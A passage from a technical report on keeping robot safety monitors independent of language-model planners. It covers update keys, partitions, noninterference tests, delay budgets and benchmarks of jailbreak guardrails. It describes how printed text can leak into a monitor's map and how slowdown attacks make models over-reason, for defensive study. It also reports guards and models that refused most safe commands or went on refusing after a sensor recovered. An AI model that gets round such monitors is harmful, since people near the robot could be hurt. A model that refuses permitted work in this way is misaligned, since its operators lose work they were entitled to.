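These provisions set outcomes and let the manufacturer choose the level of separation. A test node that can publish to /cmd_vel seems to conflict with the first requirement, and a wheel driver without a watchdog with the last. The European Union's text also has sections on the reliability of control systems and on "protection against corruption". Nemko, which sells certification services, explains in *New EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025) that machinery safety will now include protection against tampering, corrupted software and cyber-attacks.

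The rules are harder to apply to a humanoid. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy supply to its motors, which could make a standing humanoid collapse. The Regulation allows a machine to keep the power on after a stop for operational reasons, if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. But it also requires that no moving part falls when the power fails, and that machinery is stable enough not to overturn. A humanoid's fallback controller would therefore need reserve energy to lower the robot to the floor after the main battery failed.

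Monitors that contain AI face further requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. EUROGIP explains that the rules for high-risk AI in machines will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, through a further legal act due by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP lists a vision system that detects people as one example of AI that affects safety. Manufacturers should have less to prove about a monitor that applies a fixed formula to lidar distances, which gives them a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the basic check simple.

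### Updates, remote access and shared keys

A monitor on a dedicated controller with its own sensors and brake line can still receive its software from the same place as the planner. If one update server and one signing key serve both, whoever steals the key can replace both programs, and the physical separation does not protect against this common-cause failure.

The monitor's software should be updatable, because it may contain errors. Kim and colleagues also want engineers to be able to update a guardrail independently as requirements change. On the delivery robot, an update to the monitor could require a separate signing key and someone pressing a switch on the robot while it is stationary. The controller should refuse older versions, which may contain errors that an attacker knows about, and keep the motors disabled until it has checked the new software and settings.

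If a technician's remote login works on both the planner's computer and the monitor's, anyone who steals the password can access both. Remote staff can usually do their work with read-only access to the monitor, which lets them see why it stopped the robot but not change its limits.

Shared credentials can undo access control even when DDS security is on. If an integrator saves time by giving every node the same key and permissions, the planner can still publish to /cmd_vel. If all the robots in a fleet also share that key, someone who extracts it from one robot and reaches the others' network can send commands to all of them.

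Partitions are vulnerable at start-up. Jailhouse takes control only after Linux has booted, and in Yen and colleagues' design the same Linux system runs the user's applications. An attacker with full control of that system could change the partition settings before the next start or prevent the hypervisor from loading. The robot therefore needs to verify the whole start-up sequence, and the motor-enable line should stay off until the monitor is running in its own partition.

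## How can engineers check that the separation holds?

Separate boards, partitions and keys make isolation more likely but don't demonstrate it. A monitor on its own chip could still use a map whose labels come from printed signs. To find such leaks, engineers need a definition of isolation precise enough to test.

### Isolation as an equation

Let *x* be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* the planner's proposed action, and *t* all the untrusted text that reaches the robot. The monitor's decision *D* is to pass, reduce or stop the action. Isolation requires that, for every *x* and *a* and any two texts *t*₁ and *t*₂:

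*D*(*x*, *a*, *t*₁) = *D*(*x*, *a*, *t*₂)

The decision then depends only on *x* and *a*, so it can be written *D*(*x*, *a*). If the monitor keeps state, such as a stop that nobody has cleared, *x* and *a* stand for the whole history up to that moment.

The equation holds *x* and *a* fixed because text may legitimately change both. If the receptionist changes the destination from room 214 to room 220, the planner proposes a different turn. The robot then meets different people, and its sensors send data about the new situation back to the planner, in what Huang and colleagues call the feedback loop. Even a perfectly isolated monitor might stop the robot on only one of these drives, so comparing them would not show whether the monitor is isolated.

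Some designs intentionally let text add restrictions, such as a stop-word detector or a second language model that writes extra constraints. These need a weaker condition. Rank the decisions from strictest to most permissive, and let *D*₀(*x*, *a*) be the decision under the fixed rules alone. For every text *t*:

*D*(*x*, *a*, *t*) ≤ *D*₀(*x*, *a*)

False text can then stop the robot needlessly, but it can't get an action past the fixed rules.

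### Noninterference and integrity levels

The equation is a form of *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computer systems in general. They model a system as a machine that receives commands from users and gives each user an output. A group *G* doesn't interfere with user *u* if deleting all of *G*'s commands never changes *u*'s output. For every sequence of commands *w*:

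output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *w* without *G*'s commands

For the delivery robot, *G* is everyone whose text reaches the robot, and *u* is the motors. Suppose the lidar measures 2 m of free space, a visitor speaks, and the planner proposes 1 m/s. If engineers delete the visitor's remark from this sequence, the motors should receive the same speed.

This works only if the "machine" is the monitor alone and the planner's proposals count as outside input. If the machine is the whole robot, the visitor interferes with the motors through the planner. Goguen and Meseguer's framework can express this difference because it doesn't assume that influence is transitive. A policy can let the visitor influence the planner and the planner influence the monitor, yet forbid the visitor from influencing the monitor directly. The framework doesn't cover user authentication or fault tolerance,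 so engineers can't use it to establish who spoke or what happens when a chip fails.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of the Biba model, describes a system in which every program and piece of data has an integrity level based on how much it is trusted. Under the *strict integrity* policy, a program may read only data at its own level or above and change only data at its own level or below. Information therefore cannot travel from a lower level to a higher one, even through a chain of programs.

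If engineers rate the lidar and the monitor as high-integrity and the transcript and the planner as low-integrity, a strict integrity policy stops the monitor from reading the transcript, as intended. But it also stops the monitor from reading the planner's proposals, which it has to check. MITRE's looser *ring policy* lets a program read data at any level but makes the program responsible for validating it. A robot needs a mixture of the two, where the monitor can read the planner's short numerical message as long as it checks the format and range, and strict integrity applies to everything else.

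Another variant helps engineers find leaks by recording the lowest integrity level of anything that may have influenced a piece of data, without blocking any access. If software copied the words on a box into the robot's map, the map's recorded level would drop immediately, even if no decision had changed yet.

### Replaying one drive with different text

A *paired replay test* checks the equation on recorded data. Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor for one minute and its monitor makes 20 decisions a second. Engineers then have 1,200 decisions to compare:

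1. They start each replay with the same monitor software, settings and stored state.
2. They feed in the recorded distances, wheel speeds and proposed actions at their original times.
3. They leave every text channel blank in one replay. In the others they supply ordinary conversation, false reports, several languages, very long passages and malformed characters.
4. They compare the decisions one by one, along with the monitor's stored state at the end, because a changed value there might affect only a later decision.
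5. They compare how long the decisions took.

The timing comparison needs a different set-up because recorded proposals put no load on the processor. On a shared computer, a long transcript could delay the monitor by giving the planner more work. To measure this, engineers should run the real planner on each text, discard its output, and keep feeding the recorded proposals to the monitor. Delays vary a little even between identical runs, so engineers should check whether the longest delay still meets the deadline and whether delays grow with the length of the text.

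The test also needs two controls. Replaying the same text twice shows how much the results vary without a leak. Deliberately connecting the transcript to the monitor in a test build shows whether the comparison can catch a known leak.

### A leak through an object label

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor limits its speed to 0.5 m/s within 2 m of anything that might move, but allows 1 m/s near fixed furniture. It looks up the type of each object in the robot's map. The mapping software normally recognises objects by shape, but a developer has also let it use any words printed on them. A trolley stands beside the robot's path, and the engineers replay the drive with and without printing on it:

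| | Plain trolley | Trolley with printing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from lidar | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Proposed speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Type in the map | Unknown object | Fixed furniture |
| Monitor's speed limit | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Decision | Reduce to 0.5 m/s | **Pass** |

The physical state and the proposed action are the same, but the decisions differ, so the monitor fails the test. If someone then pushed the trolley into the robot's path, the robot would need about 35 cm to stop instead of 11 cm.

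Engineers could easily miss this leak if they record the map and replay it as part of *x*, because both replays would then use the same label and produce the same decision. The label is only the robot's description of the physical state (the trolley and its position), and text can change that description. The replay therefore has to start from pairs of camera images that differ only in the printing, and the mapping software has to process each image again.

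To fix the leak, the engineers could send recognised words only to the planner and build the monitor's map from shape alone. They should then run the same pair again.

Engineers could run the same kind of test on RoboGuard's second language model, which receives object labels that Ravichandran and colleagues never falsified in their tests. They could change one object's name, keep the plan the same and compare the verdicts. They should compare verdicts rather than constraints, because differently written constraints can mean the same thing. The model's output may also vary between identical runs, so engineers would need to run each version many times.

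### What other methods can establish

Replay covers only the drives and texts that engineers try, whereas *model checking* covers every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. When a requirement fails, the model checker produces the sequence of events that led to the failure. For example, one rule might be that the robot must stay still after a spoken stop until an authenticated person clears it. If the stop is stored only in temporary memory, a model checker would find this sequence: someone shouts "stop", the robot halts, a power dip restarts the monitor, the planner proposes driving, and the robot moves. Storing the stop in permanent memory removes that failure, and a second check would show whether any others remain.

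Zheng and colleagues cite a robotics example that uses *behaviour trees*, which arrange a robot's tasks in an explicit structure. Engineers can verify safety requirements for these trees in temporal logic even when some steps contain neural networks. Zheng and colleagues also cite a reachability analysis of an emergency braking system with a learned controller. Both results apply to a model of the system, so their reliability depends on how closely that model matches the real robot.

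A *proof about the code* closes part of that gap. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can serve as a separation kernel. The proof assumes that all programs running on the kernel are malicious and work together. It builds on an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, that the code matches its specification.

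On a robot, the proof would mean that the planner's partition can pass information to the monitor's partition only through channels the engineers have allowed. If they allow a channel that carries the transcript, the theorem still holds and the monitor still isn't isolated. The original result has other limits that matter here:

- It covers a computer with a single processor core.
- It doesn't allow devices to write directly to memory, as cameras and graphics processors usually do.
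- It excludes timing. A partition could run past the end of its turn by making a request to the kernel just before its time was up, which would delay the monitor.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the security proofs are now complete for 64-bit Arm processors, the type in many robot computers. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, an automatic tool can now verify the compiler's output, so engineers no longer have to trust the compiler. But the group warns that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels in the model. Timing is still an open problem, and *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) lists formal verification of seL4's protection against timing channels among the next steps. A recent seL4 release also fixed security-relevant problems in code that the proofs don't cover.

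*Runtime verification* checks a property while the robot is working. For example, the R1 humanoid's monitors aborted forbidden steps during a task. This method tests the real software in its real surroundings, but it covers only events that have happened. Isolation is harder to check this way because it requires comparing two runs, and a working robot produces only one. Engineers could run a second copy of the monitor with all text-derived inputs left blank, and raise an alarm whenever their outputs differ.

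*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see whether the safeguards respond. When Jäger and colleagues injected steering faults, the physical robot failed in ways that simulation had missed. For the delivery robot in this example, engineers could kill the planner in the middle of a message, fill the computer's memory, freeze the lidar data or restart the monitor during a stop. Each test needs a pass mark. For example, if the fallback controller takes over after 150 ms without a valid message, a robot moving at 1 m/s should stop within about 40 cm, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A pass shows only that the robot can handle the fault tested.

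### Assumptions that stay outside a proof

Goguen and Meseguer divide security work into four steps: find out what the users need, write it as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. RoboGuard's theorem, for instance, holds for whatever constraints its second model writes, including wrong ones. Engineers have to check the other assumptions separately:

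| Assumption | How it could fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors report the truth | The lidar beam passes through a glass door | Test with glass, dark surfaces and low objects |
| The rules are correct | A rule about leaving the fire exit counts an announcement as leaving | Look for plans that obey the rule and still cause the harm |
| The motion model is accurate | A wet floor doubles the braking distance | Measure stopping distances on the worst floor |
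| Every command passes through the monitor | An old test program publishes straight to the wheel driver | Try to move the motors from every program and port |
| The system starts in the intended configuration | The planner has permission to change the monitor's settings | Compare the permissions with the design at each start |

Some assumptions involve numbers that engineers cannot derive by proof. A vision-based monitor, for example, might slow the robot when its confidence that the path is clear falls below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues recommend finding such thresholds by testing near known failures, but note that the results are empirical evidence, not guarantees.

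### What a series of successes can show

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.7% for the 109 unauthorised actions that AuthGuard-R's gate rejected and about 8.2% for the 35 physical trials that RoboGuard passed. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

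These figures assume that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will face. Repeating similar trials breaks that assumption. If the 109 actions came from only ten kinds of attack, and attacks of the same kind always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent trials and the bound would rise to about 26%. Testers also have to restart the count when they fix a fault, because the earlier trials were run on a different system.

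A low average failure rate offers little protection against an adaptive attacker, who chooses the inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 gets past a monitor. A test with 109 random inputs would miss the weakness about 90% of the time, but an attacker who kept trying could eventually find such an input and then use it every time. *AuthGuard-R* proposes testing with attackers who know different amounts, from those who observe only the robot's behaviour to those who know the whole policy and the reason for each rejection. If the informed attackers do much better, the rejection messages may reveal too much.

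A deterministic gate always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers learn almost nothing by repeating a test and should try many different inputs instead. The gate in the parcel example checked seven fields. If each field can be either right or wrong, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which engineers can test in full, and the gate should accept only the one in which every field is right. Engineers should also test missing fields, missions the robot has already completed, and values at the limits, such as a mission that expires in the same second.

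An action gate that must brake at 0.47 m needs more tests at 0.46 and 0.48 m than at 3 m. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring test coverage by the hazards, interactions between objects, and conditions near the safety limits that the tests include. They note that activating more of a neural network's neurons during testing doesn't necessarily reveal more faults.

Tests that cover every written condition can't reveal one that was never written, such as the battery condition missing from AuthGuard-R. Finding these gaps requires realistic tasks and people who know what the robot is supposed to do.

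### What a test report should include

A single score can hide a serious weakness, as Steinberg and Gal's hard-stop rates did when robots stalled instead of stopping. A useful report would give at least six results:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Share of trials in which the robot carried out an unsafe action, with unauthorised actions counted separately |
| Disruption rate | Share of trials in which the robot halted, raised a false alert or stalled, with and without false text |
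| Hazard retention | Share of genuine warnings that got a response, before and after adding the defence |
| Task completion | Share of tasks finished correctly and on time, with and without an attack |
| Worst-case delay | Longest time from a sensor reading to the brake command, with the language model under full load |
| Recovery | Share of stops from which the robot resumed safely after an authorised reset, the time this took, and any unauthorised restarts |

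Each rate should come with the number of trials and an upper bound. It also matters which trials are counted. AuthGuard-R's experiment had 240 trials, but in 131 of them the planner proposed no unauthorised action, so those trials couldn't show whether the gate would block one.

The tests should also include changes that the robot ought to accept. *AuthGuard-R* proposes pairing each unauthenticated mission change with an identical one signed by the operator. The gate should reject the unsigned change and accept the signed one. This complements the replay test because the content is the same in both cases, so the verdict has to depend on whether the operator authorized the change.

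Some benchmarks already combine several of these measures, and *AuthGuard-R* describes three. SafeAgentBench mixes ordinary household tasks with explicit hazards to measure both safety and usefulness. RoboJailBench pairs harmless goals with adversarial ones and reports security alongside task performance. EmbodiedGovBench covers limits on the robot's capabilities, human override, recovery and the completeness of the robot's records. None of its descriptions mentions worst-case delay or the response to genuine spoken warnings.

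## What does separation cost in delay and reliability?

A monitor's delay determines how far away the robot must detect a person to stop in time. Engineers calculate this distance with a *delay budget*, which sets a maximum time for each step from sensing the person to stopping the wheels.

### From the lidar scan to a standstill

For the delivery robot moving at 1 m/s, a budget could look like this:

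| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Lidar finishes the scan that shows the person | 50 ms |
| Readings reach the monitor | 5 ms |
| Monitor checks the proposed speed | 5 ms |
| Stop command reaches the motor drive | 5 ms |
| Brakes begin to act | 35 ms |
| **Reaction time** | **100 ms** |
| Robot brakes at 2 m/s² | 500 ms |
| **Total** | **600 ms** |

The robot travels 0.35 m in that time. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.96 m, so the gap must be at least 1.31 m before any other margin. For a reaction time of *τ* seconds, the gap in metres is:

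gap = 1.05 + 2.6*τ*

The 1.05 m is the distance the two cover while the robot brakes, and 2.6 m/s is their combined speed before that. With a reaction time of 2 s, the gap grows to 6.25 m, which is longer than many rooms.

ISO 13855, the international standard for how far from a machine to place its safeguards, follows the same reasoning. Its basic rule is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total time until the dangerous movement stops, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them. The standard uses a *K* of 1.6 m/s for walking, so with a *T* of 0.6 s, *K* × *T* is the same 0.96 m. The delivery robot must add its own stopping distance, because the rule assumes a machine that stays in one place.

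Most of the reaction time in this budget is spent waiting. A lidar that scans ten times a second, like the one on Nesti and colleagues' rover, would add 50 ms, or 13 cm of travel. A monitor that ran on its own 50 ms timer, instead of starting when a scan arrived, could add another 13 cm. Making the 5 ms calculation faster would save at most 1.3 cm.

### How long the checks take

Checks that use only numbers fit easily within this time budget. Jäger and colleagues' Simplex monitor took an average of 0.028 ms per decision, and at most 4.13 ms, over 81,749 decisions on a physical robot. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that a safety shield took 14 ms on a robot's onboard computer, which took a median of 590 ms to choose an action.

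Checks that use a vision-language model are slower. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) took about 43 ms to replace an unsafe action with one from a safe controller, within the simulated robot's 50 ms control cycle. When it instead sampled 100 safe actions to find a closer match to the original, it took about 220 ms. The simulator paused while the filter ran, but a real robot would have kept moving.

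Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, asked four language models to control a humanoid while following safety rules. The three cloud models had median response times of 4.4 to 5.9 s, and the local model, Qwen3-8B, took 1.26 s. These times include the models' requests for sensor readings. In the main tests, the readings were synthetic and no robot moved.

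The table shows the gap the delivery robot would need if each check replaced the 5 ms calculation in its budget.

| Check | Measured time | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex monitor, worst case | 4.13 ms | 1.31 m |
| On-robot safety shield | 14 ms | 1.33 m |
| Vision-language filter, direct replacement | 43 ms | 1.41 m |
| Vision-language filter, closest safe action | 220 ms | 1.87 m |
| Local language model, median | 1.26 s | 4.6 m |
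| Cloud language models, medians | 4.4–5.9 s | 12.7–16.6 m |

A safety margin has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. One cloud model, GPT-4o-mini, took at least 13 s for one command in 20, which would require a gap of about 35 m. Newer models may respond faster, and a guard that makes a single judgement has less to do than a model controlling the whole robot. But even a half-second check would require a gap of 2.6 m, twice the original.

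Token counts are a poor measure of delay. Ravichandran and colleagues report that a RoboGuard check takes one query and about 4,330 tokens, but they give no time in seconds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard's own processing took 7.59 s per simulated household task. Checking a finished formula against a plan is quick, so the language model that writes the constraints probably takes most of that time.

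### Before the task or during motion

Distance checks, the watchdog and the stop-word detector must run while the robot moves. Signature checks, the translation of written rules and a language model's review of the plan can run before it sets off. Speaker verification should also run before it sets off, because even with fast software it needs several seconds of speech to be reasonably accurate.

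Some context changes after the robot sets off. RoboGuard spent 7.59 s on a household task, long enough for a person to walk 12 m, so a constraint about where someone is standing may be out of date before the robot can use it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a slow loop that uses a language model to set limits and a fast loop that enforces them about 100 times a second without interpreting any language.

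The fast loop needs a cautious default until new limits arrive. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate restrict the robot's movement while the decision gate is still processing. For example, the delivery robot could slow down when it enters a crowded lobby and speed up only after the context check finishes.

### What slower guards gain

Wang and colleagues also tested whether slower guards prevent more harm. They gave a GPT-4o planner 300 harmful household instructions, disguised in five ways, and 300 safe ones. Among the guards, AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained safety classifiers, and RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each action.

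| Guard | What it checks | Harmful outcomes under attack | Safe tasks blocked | Guard's time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The request, as text | 20.1% | 2.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan, as text | 21.2% | 21.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| EMBGuard | The plan, as text | 19.6% | 31.1% | 0.12–0.60 s |
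| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.81 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks with it, compared with 64.8% without a guard.

The classifier that read the request offered the best compromise, but it has no information isolation, because an attacker controls the request. The disguises were designed to fool the planner, so the results don't show how well the classifier would resist attacks aimed at the classifier itself. RoboGuard, which never receives the request, reduced harmful outcomes to 23.9%, a much weaker result than the 2.3% in its own simulations, where it guarded a navigation robot against different hazards.

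### When one cause defeats both safeguards

Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe action once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If the two fail independently:

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ unsafe actions per hour

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a false entry in a map that both use. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

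0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

For 20 robots that each work eight hours a day, an unsafe action would get through about every 12 working days instead of every 625. Making the monitor ten times more accurate on the other 95% would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for almost all the failures.

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously:

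| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The independent case is on the border between levels a and b, and the shared-cause case is worse than level a. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the levels describe failures of the safety function itself, such as a stop output that sticks. A controller with level d hardware could still miss one hazard in 1,000 because its lidar can't detect glass.

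To get below 10⁻⁶ unsafe actions per hour in this example, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe proposals, whatever the cause. Showing this by testing would take about 30,000 unsafe proposals without a miss, or three million hours of operation at one every 100 hours. Engineers can create unsafe proposals much faster in a laboratory, but they might not reproduce the shared causes of failure that occur in service. They therefore also have to design those causes out, for example by giving the monitor its own sensors and map. Kim and colleagues call for measures of how strongly a planner and a guard share failures when both use large models.

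### One monitor or several

Adding a second monitor that can stop the robot reduces missed hazards but increases false stops. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe deliveries, independently of the others. Treating each delivery as one decision gives:

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Safe deliveries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 2% |
| Two monitors, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 3.96% |
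| Two monitors, both must agree to stop | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Three monitors, any can stop the robot | 0.0001% | 5.88% |
| Three monitors, two must agree to stop | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Requiring two monitors to agree before stopping the robot causes fewer false stops but more missed hazards. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both compared with a single monitor, but it needs three sets of sensors and a reliable component to count the votes. The monitors must also fail independently. If one hazard in 200 is a glass door that no lidar detects, and all the monitors rely on lidar, every one of these arrangements will miss at least 0.5% of hazards.

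Voting makes sense only among monitors that can detect the same hazard. If a temperature sensor reports an overheating motor, two distance sensors shouldn't be able to outvote it. Monitors for different hazards must each be able to stop the robot alone, so their false stops add up.

Designers can reduce those stops by coordinating the monitors. Kim and colleagues warn that if every monitor applies its strictest rule, the robot can stop needlessly or get plans it can't carry out. In their hot-pan example, the decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it 1 m from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 m. The robot stops only if there isn't enough room.

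### When the monitor is lost

A robot *fails closed* if it stops whenever its monitor is unavailable. It can instead continue in a *reduced mode* with tighter limits. The right choice depends on which checks still work.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports that moving the choice of action to a nearby computer cut the median decision time from 590 to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions timed out. A robot making decisions continuously at that pace would have a time-out about every 40 seconds, so stopping each time would make it unusable. When a decision times out, the robot uses its own slower computer instead. The safety shield, which takes 14 ms, always runs on the robot.

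If the delivery robot loses its context check but keeps its distance check, it could continue at 0.3 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, slowing to that speed reduces the gap it needs from 1.31 m to 0.45 m. Slowing down doesn't make up for a slow distance check, because the person keeps walking, and with a reaction time of 2 s the robot would still need 4.1 m. If it loses the distance check altogether, it should stop.

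Bajrami and colleagues designed their system to stop the robot when the camera is lost. In a single test, a Unitree G1 humanoid did not move after someone disconnected its camera. In the text-only trials, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after the camera reconnected. Ordinary code should therefore track whether a sensor is working and decide when the robot may leave reduced mode.

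A language-model check can also fail by never finishing. In an early trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without completing its answer, leaving the robot unresponsive. The researchers then limited every model to 20 function calls per turn. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends hard limits on time and tokens because attackers can make a model reason for much longer than usual. When a safety check reaches its limit, the robot should treat the action as unapproved, so that an attacker who delays the check could slow the robot down but couldn't get the action approved.

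### Hardware, upkeep and lost work

None of these evaluations prices a separate monitor, but the sources of cost can be inferred from the equipment. A stopping rule can run on a microcontroller, although safety-certified lidars and controllers cost much more than ordinary ones. Bajrami and colleagues ran their local model on an RTX 3090 graphics card, which would also need power and cooling on a robot. A cloud guard avoids that hardware but has running costs. At 4,330 tokens per check, running RoboGuard once a minute would use about 2.1 million tokens in an eight-hour day.

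Fixed checks need work in advance. Jäger and colleagues took about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one configuration of a fallback controller, so verifying all 24 candidates one after another would take about 40 hours. Engineers would have to repeat some of this work after any change that affects how the robot moves, such as new wheels or a heavier load.

Written rules need continuing attention. When SafeGate finds a hazard that matches none of its templates, someone has to write a new template before the command can go ahead, because answering a question isn't enough. Obi and colleagues found that SafeGate referred 4.8% of safe commands to a person. A fleet that receives 200 safe commands a day would have about 10 referrals, compared with about 96 if GPT-4o judged the commands alone. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that too many such requests can overwhelm operators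 and add delay.

Moving a numerical limit out of the language model can also let the robot do more. One of Bajrami and colleagues' rules allowed movement at up to 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 m. Each session included 17 commands to move faster than that, and the correct response was to move at 30%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given its full conversation history, moved at 30% an average of 1.8 times per session and refused to move most of the other times. In simulation, the larger Qwen3-30B never broke a rule, but it refused 62% of all commands. An ordinary speed limiter would have let the robot move at 30% all 17 times.
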